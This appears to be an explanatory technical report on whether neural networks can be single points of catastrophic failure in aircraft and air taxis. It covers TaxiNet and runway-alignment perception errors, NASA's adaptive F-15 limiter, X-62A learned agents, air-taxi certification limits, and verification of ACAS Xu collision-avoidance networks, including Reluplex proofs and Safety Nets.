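Investigators traced Ariane's failure to one conversion instruction. The TaxiNet researchers found the runway marking that triggered the network's failure but could not identify a faulty weight. Each weight may be reasonable on its own, and the mistake lies in how thousands of them combine. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal parts compute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies their methods to runway images but says that fully explaining a deep network is still not possible.

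Finding a trigger is still useful, because developers can add more images of it and retrain. But training adjusts weights that the network also uses for everything else. For example, a network with a single weight *w* might estimate the distance from the centre line as *w* × *x*, where *x* is a feature of the image. In an afternoon image, *x* is 2 and the true distance is 2 metres, so a weight of 1 is correct. In a night image, *x* is 1 and the true distance is 3 metres, so the same weight gives an estimate that is 2 metres short.

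Retraining on both images to minimise the total squared error gives *w* = 1.4. The night estimate improves from 1 metre to 1.4, but the afternoon estimate worsens from 2 metres to 2.8. A real network has many more weights and may be able to fit both images, but training does not guarantee that its other answers will stay the same.

The results from Paul and colleagues show the same kind of trade-off. A network trained only on overcast images had an error of 1.2 on overcast images and 78.5 on night images. Training on all four lighting conditions cut the night error to 15.7 but raised the overcast error to 2.7. Most engineers would accept that trade-off if the larger overcast error were still safe.

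Retraining can change which objects a network detects as targets. Bougacha and colleagues added runways just outside the intended approach area to their training targets. The detector then found 7,808 of the 8,178 such runways in the test images, up from 4,632. Its score inside the intended area, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.70 to 0.63, mostly because the scoring method counted the extra runways as false alarms. When the researchers accepted those runways as valid targets, the score returned to about 0.70.

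Chakraborty and colleagues warn that retraining on known failures may introduce new ones, so developers have to keep searching for failures. Corrections to conventional software carry a similar risk, as the A320's L104 update suggests. But programmers can use trace links and code structure to judge which functions a change could affect, whereas developers who retrain a network have to treat all its earlier test results as out of date.

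### Are networks unpredictable and untestable?

A neural network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, as long as the computer performs the arithmetic in the same order. People often call neural networks unpredictable, which is usually wrong if they mean random. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a network's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable" but follow statistical patterns in the training data.

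Training involves chance, so two runs on the same images can produce networks that behave differently. Once engineers freeze the weights, the remaining difficulty is practical, because they can't work out what the network will do with a new image by reading the requirements or the weights. They have to run it, and the result for one image may be a poor guide to the next.

Networks that take full-size images cannot be tested exhaustively, as is often claimed, but neither can large programs. Forsberg and colleagues give the example of a 512 by 512 pixel picture in which each pixel can be any of 2²⁴ colours. The number of possible pictures has about 1.9 million digits. A program with only two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests per second, and the behaviour of most aircraft software also depends on what happened earlier in the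 flight.

The main difference is how much testers can learn from one test. If a program compares wheel speed with a limit, engineers can read the code and confirm that it treats every speed above the limit alike, so a few tests represent them all. Engineers cannot inspect an image-recognition network in the same way to confirm which images it treats alike, and it may give different answers for two photographs that look the same to a person.

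Engineers can check some small networks more thoroughly than ordinary code. A simple network takes the same number of steps for every input, so it can't get stuck in an endless loop. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Software can work through the patterns, often ruling out many at once, and prove that no input within a given range produces a forbidden output. Engineers have done this for collision avoidance networks with a few numerical inputs.

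Such proofs need small networks and a precise statement of what is forbidden. Each greyscale image for the alignment network was reduced from 32,768 pixels to 128 so that a verification tool could analyse the network. Even then, a proof about every possible set of 128 pixel values would include patterns that no camera could produce, and nobody has a formula that separates these from images of real runways.

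### Silent errors and shared training data

The danger of a single point of failure depends mostly on whether a wrong answer comes with a warning and whether the backup makes the same mistake. Conventional software can have both problems. MCAS issued wrong commands without detecting an error, and Ariane's two inertial units ran the same program. Both problems are harder to find in trained networks.

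The Ariane and UK flight planning programs at least stopped when they received a value they could not handle. A network mostly multiplies and adds, which it can do with almost any image, so an unusual image does not normally make it stop. It will calculate a distance from a picture of fog just as it does from a picture of a clear runway, and the flight management system will receive an ordinary-looking number unless engineers add a separate check.

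A wrong answer from a network can be more dangerous than no answer. Luettig and colleagues studied a network that identifies which device someone has connected to a shared aircraft computer. If it failed to recognise anything, the emergency lighting might not work, which they classed as hazardous. If it mistook another device for a lamp and powered it, that device might catch fire, which they classed as catastrophic.

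The alignment system has three cameras, each feeding its own network. Suppose the three networks are copies, and a gap in the training data makes each badly wrong on one landing in 100,000. Because they have the same weights and receive images of the same runway, all three could be wrong together on close to one landing in 100,000, rather than the roughly one in 10¹⁵ expected if their errors were independent. Three different networks trained on the same images would still learn from data with the same missing conditions and wrong labels.

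Paul and colleagues put an input filter in front of each network to block images unlike those it was trained on. When the filter works, the aircraft gets no estimate instead of a wrong one. But if all three filters block images of the same unusual runway, the aircraft loses all its steering data, which the safety assessment also classes as catastrophic.

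## Where could one network bring down an aircraft or an air taxi?

The harm a wrong output can do depends on the network's job. A perceiving network estimates where the runway, other aircraft or a clear landing site is. A deciding network chooses a manoeuvre, using information from other equipment. A commanding network moves the control surfaces or sets the speed of the motors. The table shows how one wrong output from each type of network could lead to an accident.

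| Position | Wrong output | Path to the accident | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Places the centre line 10 metres too far left | The autopilot steers accurately to the wrong place and the aircraft leaves the runway | A different kind of sensor, a satellite position, or a pilot who can see the runway |
| Deciding | Turns towards another aircraft | The flight controls fly the turn exactly as ordered, and the aircraft collide | A separate collision check that can override the turn, or a manoeuvre by the other aircraft |
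| Commanding | Orders full nose-up elevator | The aircraft stalls, or the load breaks its structure | A limiter between the network and the actuators that acts within a fraction of a second |

When a network that perceives or decides is wrong, everything after it can work as designed and still pass the error on to the wheels or wings. Errors in a network that issues control commands leave the least time to react, but they are easier to recognise because a limiter can compare each command with what the structure can bear. A wrong position estimate usually takes longer to cause harm, but checking it requires another way to locate the runway.

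Many wrong outputs do no harm. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a lorry but still keeps a safe distance.

### Steering towards the wrong line

TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, shows how a perception error becomes a movement. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the equations for a simulated Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second. The network estimates the distance *p* from the centre line, in metres, and the heading error *θ*, in degrees. A handwritten rule then sets the steering angle:

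φ = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

Suppose the aircraft is rolling straight along the centre line when the network mistakes the left edge marking for the centre line. The network places the aircraft 10 metres too far right, so the rule sets the steering to 7.4 degrees left. If the error stays constant and the wheelbase is 5 metres, the aircraft is 1.5 metres off the line after about 2.6 seconds, which breaks Boeing's limit for TaxiNet. It passes the 5-metre limit that Sharifi and colleagues use after just over 6 seconds. It eventually settles 10 metres left of the centre line, where the network estimates its offset as zero.

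The faster an aircraft is moving, the less time there is to correct a heading error. An error of 3 degrees carries it sideways at about 0.26 metres per second when it taxis at 5 metres per second, and at about 2.6 metres per second when it rolls at 50 metres per second after touchdown.

An accurate satellite position would soon reveal the mistake. But it would also provide much of the same information as the network, so the aircraft needs the camera most when this check is unavailable, for example when someone is jamming the satellite signals.

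*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* tested TaxiNet in more than 4,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, at different times of day and in different weather. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it. In only 55 percent of runs, the aircraft got within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first 10 seconds and stayed there. It left the runway in 9.1 percent. When the researchers gave the steering rule the true position instead of the network's estimate, the aircraft passed the tests it had failed, so the network was responsible for all of the failures.

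Dim early-morning light caused some of the failures, and the aircraft's own shadow moving across the image in the afternoon caused others. The aircraft also veered off where another runway crossed the one it was on. Retraining the network on the same number of images, spread more evenly over these conditions, cut the share of runs that left the runway to 0.6 percent, but the new network still failed at the crossing. Many runs began from awkward positions, so these percentages are not accident rates for ordinary taxiing.

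Random noise in the images can also make the network fail. In *SAVER* (2024), an aircraft that started 5 metres from the line had less than a 90 percent chance of being within 1 metre of it after taxiing 100 metres with noisy images.

### A runway alignment system at level A

Paul and colleagues apply the same kind of network to a more dangerous moment, just after touchdown, when the aircraft has to point its nose along the runway while it slows. They imagine such a system taking over if the pilots are incapacitated, as the pilots were on Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005. They consider one version in which a pilot can override the autopilot and another with no human to do so. A failure could be catastrophic in both, so they assume level A.

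Each of the three cameras feeds its own perception unit, which contains an input filter and a network. The flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates.

The researchers trained the network on 179,327 simulated images and had another 26,396 for testing. All show the runway from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna. Pre-processing removes the sky and the aircraft's nose, divides the rest into 128 blocks and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each to produce the network's 128 inputs.

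The table gives the full set of error scores for networks trained and tested in different light. Lower scores are better.

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on all four conditions did better at night than the one trained only on night images, so a shortage of night images in training does not fully explain the poor night scores. Darkness, or the reduction to 128 values, may remove information that the network needs.

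The scores are sums of squared errors, so if the units are metres and degrees, a score of 15.7 means that the typical (root-mean-square) distance error is at most √15.7, or about 4 metres. The distance error may be much smaller, because the angle error also contributes to the score. Paul and colleagues do not report the two errors separately, nor do they report the worst single error, which matters more than the average when one bad landing can be fatal.

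Their safety assessment lists six failure conditions at three levels and classes all of them as catastrophic:

| Level | No output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | Incorrect steering |
| Three perception units together | No correction data from any unit | Hazardously misleading correction data |
| Network | The filter blocks images that no longer resemble the training data | Noise or distortion that was missing from training leads to a wrong estimate |

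Paul and colleagues also consider an aircraft with only the right-wing unit. If its network gives a wrong answer to an ordinary image, nothing inside the unit can detect the mistake, because the unit has no information about the runway beyond what the network learned from its training data. The wrong answer could lead directly to incorrect steering. The network would then be a single point of catastrophic failure, which is why the design has three units.

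### Are the three networks the same?

Paul and colleagues describe a trained network in each of the three units, but they consider only one model, the one trained on all four lighting conditions. They never say that the units use different networks, so all three presumably use copies of that model.

Three exact copies of the network would disagree on every landing, even on ordinary runways, because the network was trained only on the view from the right wing. If the wing cameras are 5 metres to either side of the nose camera and the aircraft is exactly on the centre line, the right-wing copy correctly reports 0. The nose camera sees the line straight ahead. From the right wing, that view would mean the aircraft was 5 metres too far left, so the nose copy reports 5 metres left. The left-wing copy reports 10 metres left.

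Engineers would notice this in early tests. They could shift the images to compensate or train a separate network for each camera. Separate networks would have different weights but could still make the same mistakes because they learned from the same simulated runway.

The design's main defence against wrong estimates is a rule that the flight management system must announce a failure when all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The system does not announce a failure under this rule if two units agree on the same wrong position.

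The study does not specify the length of a cycle, which also affects how far the aircraft drifts. At 20 cycles per second, the rule takes half a second, and an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second with a 3-degree heading error drifts 1.3 metres in that time. At one cycle per second, the rate at which the training images were captured, the rule takes ten seconds, and the aircraft would drift 26 metres and leave a runway 45 metres wide.

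An announcement also helps only if someone or something else can steer. A pilot might take over in the supervised version, but without a pilot, the aircraft goes from being steered incorrectly to not being steered at all, which is also catastrophic.

The study is not FAA policy, and it was meant to test a way of arguing for safety, not to build a system. It lists the failure probability of a network as an open question, so engineers have no number to enter in the fault tree.

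### A landing aid that can stay silent

Losing the network's output is less serious if the crew can abandon the landing. *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén) assesses a fictional "Smart Eye" that helps a pilot land in fog. Its networks search images from infrared and low-light sensors for runway lights, surfaces and markings, and the system reports any it finds to the pilot.

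If the Smart Eye has found no runway features by the height at which the pilot must decide whether to land, the pilot climbs away and tries again. Forsberg and colleagues class this failure as minor. They class losing the features below that height as major, and losing them in the last 100 feet as hazardous. They class matching a detected object to the wrong runway feature as catastrophic at any point, because the pilot cannot detect the error and will follow the guidance into the ground.

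Forsberg and colleagues' design compares each object that the networks find with a stored map of the runway's lights and markings. A false light reaches the pilot only if the network is wrong and the map is also corrupt or out of date. The detected and mapped locations must come from independent sources, or one error could corrupt both. Forsberg and colleagues consider a double failure extremely unlikely, but they don't estimate its probability.

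This is a much stronger check than a second copy of the network, but it works only because runway lights stay in the same place. A map cannot show a vehicle that has just driven onto the runway. Forsberg and colleagues left obstacle detection out of the Smart Eye because it would have complicated the example.

### NASA's F-15

In the 2000s, NASA flew an F-15 with a neural network in its flight control system. The network was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. Unlike the frozen networks described so far, it kept changing its weights in flight. It learned from the difference between the motion the pilot asked for and the aircraft's actual motion, and added corrections to the commands of a conventional controller.

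*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes an aircraft whose normal flight control system had four channels, but whose network ran on a single processor. This kept the hardware and software simple but left the network without redundancy. The engineers worried most about a hardover, in which the network would order a control surface to move quickly to an extreme position and stay there.

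Their first monitor switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded set limits. When they simulated a nose-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed just inside the limit. Both results were unacceptable. The pilots had asked for no more than 2 g of vertical change when the network disengaged.

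The engineers then added a limiter that checked the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. Commands could change quickly within a narrow window, but the window itself could move only slowly. If the network's command kept moving in one direction and reached the edge of the window, the limiter held it back and stopped the network from learning. If this lasted more than a set time, a tenth of a second in pitch, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws. In simulation, the limiter kept a nose-up hardover to about 2.3 g.

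Larson and colleagues also simulated a hardover at each half-second of every planned manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 simulations. If a simulation put more than 80 percent of the design limit load on any part of the structure, they did not fly the test unless further analysis cleared it. The limiter disengaged the network too readily in some simulations, mostly those with the largest failures, when a pilot would most need help.

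*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes tests in which the aircraft behaved as if a stabilator, one of its movable tail surfaces, had frozen. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, summarises the earlier flights. The network showed promise with simulated damage that made the aircraft less stable, but it gave little or no benefit when a control surface failed. It also made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other. According to Bosworth, the safety system disengaged the network only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

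The F-15 could fly without the network, so the network was not a single point of catastrophic failure as long as the limiter worked. An aircraft with real damage might not be able to fly without the network. If the conventional controller could no longer control the aircraft and the network was keeping it in the air, switching the network off would remove the only working controller.

### The X-62A and newer F-16s

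The X-62A is a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. In 2023, learned agents flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. (DARPA is the US defence department's research agency.) The programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements.

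Kohler calls this the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems. NASA's F-15 had already flown with a learning network in its flight controls, but that network only corrected the aircraft's response to the pilot's commands, whereas the X-62A's agents set the aircraft's course.

Safety pilots on board could disengage the agents independently, and they never had to during the dogfights. However, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could have stopped an agent that went wrong gradually, but probably not one that suddenly turned towards the other aircraft at the closest point.

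An automatic safeguard can react faster. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural controller flew a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft. A conventional safety layer overrode the controller and made the evasive manoeuvre.

In September 2024 the real X-62A flew with a similar limiter, which blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The limiter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). The tests are good evidence that the limiter works on a real aircraft, but only indirect evidence that it could keep a network within those limits, because a human was flying.

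*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a hypothetical test of a neural network that flies one aircraft into formation with another. An automatic safety system would keep the aircraft apart and inside a set area, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. The test would take place only in clear weather and within a fixed altitude range that rules out hitting the ground. The testers would also use a scripted controller to create dangerous situations for the safety system, rather than rely on the network to produce them.

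Development has since become faster and the tasks broader. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team trained a new type of network to fly the X-62A within six months, whereas earlier agents could take years. It also notes that the aircraft did not yet use real-world sensors. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents using data from an infrared search pod had made 27 intercepts in eight flights. The aircraft is now exposed to perception errors as well as bad decisions, because an agent that relies on such a sensor can make a sensible decision based on a wrong position.

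In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying another modified F-16, with a human supervising. Unlike the X-62A, which is one of a kind, this aircraft belongs to a group of converted fighters. All these flights show that learned agents can fly demanding manoeuvres. But military test crews accept risks that airline passengers do not, and a few dozen flights are too few to show that a catastrophic error is extremely improbable.

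### Why air taxis have fewer fallbacks

An air taxi is a small, usually electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically with a few passengers. EASA's special condition for these aircraft, first published in 2019, has an Enhanced category for those that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas. Catastrophic failure conditions in this category must meet the same limit as on an airliner, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and must not result from a single failure. The functions involved need level A development. The aircraft must be able to continue to its destination or another suitable landing site after a failure. The Basic category has looser limits for aircraft with few seats and allows a controlled emergency landing instead.

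The FAA's 2024 criteria for Joby's air taxi also require catastrophic conditions to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's numerical threshold for that term varies. For small conventional aeroplanes, its guidance ranges from 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for the simplest class to 10⁻⁹ for the largest.

Air taxis have less time and energy for recovery than airliners. Hovering takes much more power than cruising on a wing. With invented figures, an air taxi that arrives with 10 kilowatt-hours of usable energy, cruises at 100 kilowatts and hovers at 400 could cruise for six more minutes or hover for a minute and a half. An airliner normally plans to land with at least 30 minutes of fuel.

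A hovering aircraft cannot glide, even if it has wings. If it lost all thrust at a height of 30 metres, it would hit the ground in about 2.5 seconds. A pilot could do little in that time, but could help with slower failures by looking out of the window or choosing another landing site. Without a pilot on board, the aircraft needs equipment for those tasks, or a supervisor on the ground with a working data link and enough time to understand the problem.

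This changes the severity of the Smart Eye's failures. Failing to find runway features was minor because the pilot could climb away and try again. The same failure could be catastrophic for an air taxi with no pilot and a minute of hover left to find its landing pad.

A wrong answer is harder to guard against. Suppose a network reports that a landing pad is clear when a maintenance worker is standing on it. An air taxi descending at 1.5 metres per second from a height of 30 metres would land in 20 seconds, and its flight controls would follow the descent accurately. A radar on the aircraft, a camera on the ground or a remote supervisor could interrupt the landing, but a stored map could not because it would not show the worker.

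### Pilotless does not mean neural

The first air taxis can fly without a neural network. Joby's and Archer's designs carry a pilot and use fly-by-wire computers with control laws that engineers wrote.

Removing the pilot does not require a network either. China's aviation regulator certified the EHang EH216-S, a two-seater with no pilot, in 2023. The aircraft follows preplanned routes while staff monitor it from the ground. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, presented its own pilotless air taxi in 2022. Wisk said the aircraft's decisions would come from deterministic software that follows set procedures, and that people on the ground would supervise every flight.

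Designers have more reason to use networks for vision. In 2020 Airbus completed a project in which an A350 test aircraft used machine-learning image recognition to help it taxi, take off and land. Most of the project's roughly 500 flights were to collect video. Daedalean, the company that worked with EASA on assurance for neural networks, developed vision systems for finding runways and other aircraft. Such systems could eventually do work that now depends on a pilot's eyes.

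*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains why a network is also hardest to justify here. For a task with a few numerical inputs, such as collision avoidance, conventional alternatives exist, and developers use a network mainly to save memory or computing time. Networks are especially good at interpreting images, but vision networks are very large and lack precise requirements. Cofer concluded that simple networks might be acceptable up to level A, but complex vision networks could not yet meet the certification objectives.

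## What do tests of neural collision avoidance show?

Collision avoidance is the best-studied case of a small network with a few numerical inputs. Airliners carry TCAS, an automatic system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be less than a minute away. The networks discussed here imitate its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X).

An aircraft collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection, after planned routes and air traffic control, so a missing advisory leads to a collision only if the other layers have already failed. A wrong advisory can cause harm by itself, because it can send an aircraft that would have passed safely into the path of another. Pilots may not question it, because their procedures give these advisories priority over controllers' instructions, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance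 Systems*.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote, while ACAS X looks up scores that a computer calculated in advance. The designers began with a Markov decision process, a model in which someone repeatedly chooses an action and chance affects what happens next. In the vertical version of ACAS X, a state is the height difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. The model allows for slow pilots and for random manoeuvres by the other aircraft (the intruder). It penalises near-collisions heavily, and alerts and changes of direction lightly.

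The computer solves the model backwards from the moment of closest approach. Suppose a near-collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 10. If doing nothing leads to a near-collision with a probability of 0.2, its expected cost is 200. If climbing reduces the probability to 0.01, its expected cost is 10 + 10 = 20, so climbing is better. The computer stores both scores and moves one step earlier, where it uses the better score, 20, as the cost of reaching this state. In general, the score of action *a* in state *s* is

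Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

where C is the immediate cost, P is the probability of each next state s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available there.

In flight, ACAS X can't determine the intruder's exact position, so it averages each advisory's stored scores over the intruder's possible positions and picks the advisory with the best average. If there are several intruders, it compares the scores for each. Both steps require the scores for all the advisories, not just the name of the best one.

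The standardised ACAS X uses these tables and contains no neural network. Researchers proposed networks as a way to compress the tables.

### From gigabytes to megabytes

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) examines ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which can order left and right turns. Its full horizontal table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing some of the entries where scores changed smoothly made the table 180 times smaller, but it still took up over 2 gigabytes, and it had to be below about 120 megabytes to fit on older certified flight computers. A neural network with roughly 600,000 weights needed only 2.4 megabytes.

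The network chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02 percent of states. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was lower with the network (1.27 in 10,000) than with the table (1.55 in 10,000). In a near-collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and fewer than one in ten would be an actual collision. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smooth output, since the table's output jumped from one stored point to the next.

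The network was also 50 times slower than the table, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small ones, each for a different combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft reach the same height. The first set was less safe than the table. After two changes to the training, the networks had about 1,451 near-collisions in 10 million encounters, against 1,472 for the table. Although these totals are close, the networks and the table may fail in different encounters.

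Julian and Kochenderfer then published two simplified systems that anyone can study, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019).

| System | Table | Networks | Same advisory as the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early ACAS Xu, single network | Over 2 GB | 2.4 MB | 97.98% |
| HorizontalCAS | 40.6 MB | 442 KB | 97.9% |
| VerticalCAS | 1.22 GB | 103 KB | 94.9% |

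The VerticalCAS figures exaggerate the saving, because the networks cover only intruders in level flight while the table also covers climbing and descending ones.

### What Reluplex proved

Simulations can miss a dangerous input that lies between the ones tested. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program of the same name for proving that no input in a given range produces a forbidden output. If such an input exists, the program can find it.

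Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks the researchers tested had 300 units, too many to try every pattern of active and inactive units. Reluplex therefore starts without choosing a pattern. It solves the network's linear equations with the standard simplex method, and temporarily lets units break the rule that negative sums become zero. It then repairs the units that break the rule one at a time, and considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when repeated repairs fail.

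One property says that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". The inputs are the distance ρ in feet, the direction θ of the intruder and its relative heading ψ in radians, and the two speeds in feet per second. The property covers every input with

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

and, because the lowest score wins in these networks, it requires

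score(clear) > min{score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right)}.

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in about eight hours in total. The other nine properties gave mixed results. Reluplex timed out on four networks for one property and on the only network tested for another. It also found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, confirming a fault that had appeared in simulations. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged this behaviour acceptable.

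Two aircraft at the same height would still have a near-collision even if the network satisfied the head-on property every time. At the speeds the property covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways.

### Do the aircraft stay apart?

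Answering this requires a proof that follows the aircraft through a series of advisories in a closed loop. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no one had yet proved that the ACAS Xu networks avoid collisions from every starting position.

Julian and Kochenderfer had tried this on their simplified systems. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the network could give within each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until the reachable cells included a near-collision or no new cells appeared. The analysis of HorizontalCAS required 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time.

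| System | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Pilot responds at once, with acceleration within 5 ft/s² of the expected value | Proved safe |
| VerticalCAS | The same, but within 6 ft/s² | Not proved |
| VerticalCAS | Pilot up to three seconds late | Not proved, until a new rule blocked repeated reversals |
| HorizontalCAS | Exact turn rates, own speed 200 ft/s, intruder at 185 ft/s | Proved to stay 1,046 feet apart |
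| HorizontalCAS | Turn rates up to 0.2 degrees per second off | Proved only after retraining, which made alerts more frequent |
| HorizontalCAS | Equal speeds | Not proved |
| HorizontalCAS | Position errors of up to 5 percent | Not proved |

A "not proved" result leaves open whether the aircraft would collide. The method assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, so some of the paths it finds could never happen. But the late-pilot result reveals a plausible weakness. The network issued an advisory to descend while the pilot was still following an earlier one to climb, then reversed its advice to match the new positions, and this could continue until the aircraft met.

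Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward from every possible near-collision to calculate which earlier positions could have led to it. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid so that they only had to run the networks on a finite number of inputs. Whenever they could trace a near-collision back to aircraft outside the system's range of about 10 nautical miles, they replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

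Tests usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, even though they made the networks' task easier by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. In one case, a faster intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its way, but the networks turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran proved that the rounded version was safe when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof does not cover the original networks without rounding. At slightly lower speeds the proof failed, and they found a near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

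They also ran random simulations for comparison. When the height difference stayed at zero, they found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch of 1.5 million encounters. When the height difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one near-collision in every 14 batches. Across 150 million encounters of this second kind, the fastest aircraft in a near-collision was flying at 343 feet per second. An engineer relying on these simulations could easily conclude that only slow aircraft were at risk. The rates are poor estimates of the risk in real traffic, because the simulations sampled all speeds and directions equally.

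It isn't clear how many of these failures come from the compression. The networks copied an early version of the table, and Bak and Tran did not report how the table handled the same encounters. They suggest that a longer range might prevent one failure, in which a slow aircraft starts its turn too late. If so, the original design may have helped cause it.

Vertical networks have also given dangerous advice. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) found an encounter in which the network advised a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then unsafely reversed this to a descent at the same rate.

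### Proofs and rounded numbers

Even a successful proof can be wrong about the computer on the aircraft, because proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic and ignore the rounding described earlier. Suppose that exact arithmetic gives a left turn a score of 1 and "clear of conflict" a score of 1.000000001. The network picks the advisory with the lower score, so in the proof it picks the left turn. But a common 32-bit format stores both scores as 1, so the computer may pick either.

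The verifier can have the same problem. Reluplex uses rounded numbers because exact fractions would usually make it at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one in a million. The *Reluplex* paper acknowledges that these precautions do not guarantee a correct result. Bak and Tran likewise warn that rounding can make network verifiers unsound, meaning they may declare a false property proved.

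Engineers can reduce the risk by proving that the right advisory's score is better than every other advisory's by more than the largest possible rounding error. They can also run the real network on every input it will receive, as Bak and Tran did with their grid. The results then include the network's rounding errors, as long as the aircraft's computer rounds the same way.

### Storing the network's mistakes

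A Safety Net uses this second approach. Engineers train a network on the table, run it on every entry, and store the right answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, conventional software checks this list first and uses the network only if it finds no correction.

A toy version has ten entries, for an intruder 1 to 10 kilometres away:

| Distance (km) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
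|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | Turn | Turn | Turn | Turn | Turn | None | None | None | None | None |
| Network | Turn | Turn | Turn | Turn | **None** | None | None | None | None | None |
| Correction | | | | | Turn | | | | | |
| Final answer | Turn | Turn | Turn | Turn | Turn | None | None | None | None | None |

The network is right nine times out of ten, and adding a list with a single correction makes the combination right every time. A worse network would need a longer list, but the combination would be just as accurate. Because the network never has to handle an entry outside the table, engineers can train and test it on the same data, which would be a serious mistake in most machine learning.

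Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), built Safety Nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They compared networks of different sizes and designs, and found that three to five hidden layers with about 50 to 100 units each worked best. The networks they chose reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries in each system, and the corrections supplied the rest. (A MiB, or mebibyte, is about 5 percent larger than a megabyte.)

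| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Table entries (grid points) | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement of the networks alone | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Agreement with corrections | 100% | 100% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
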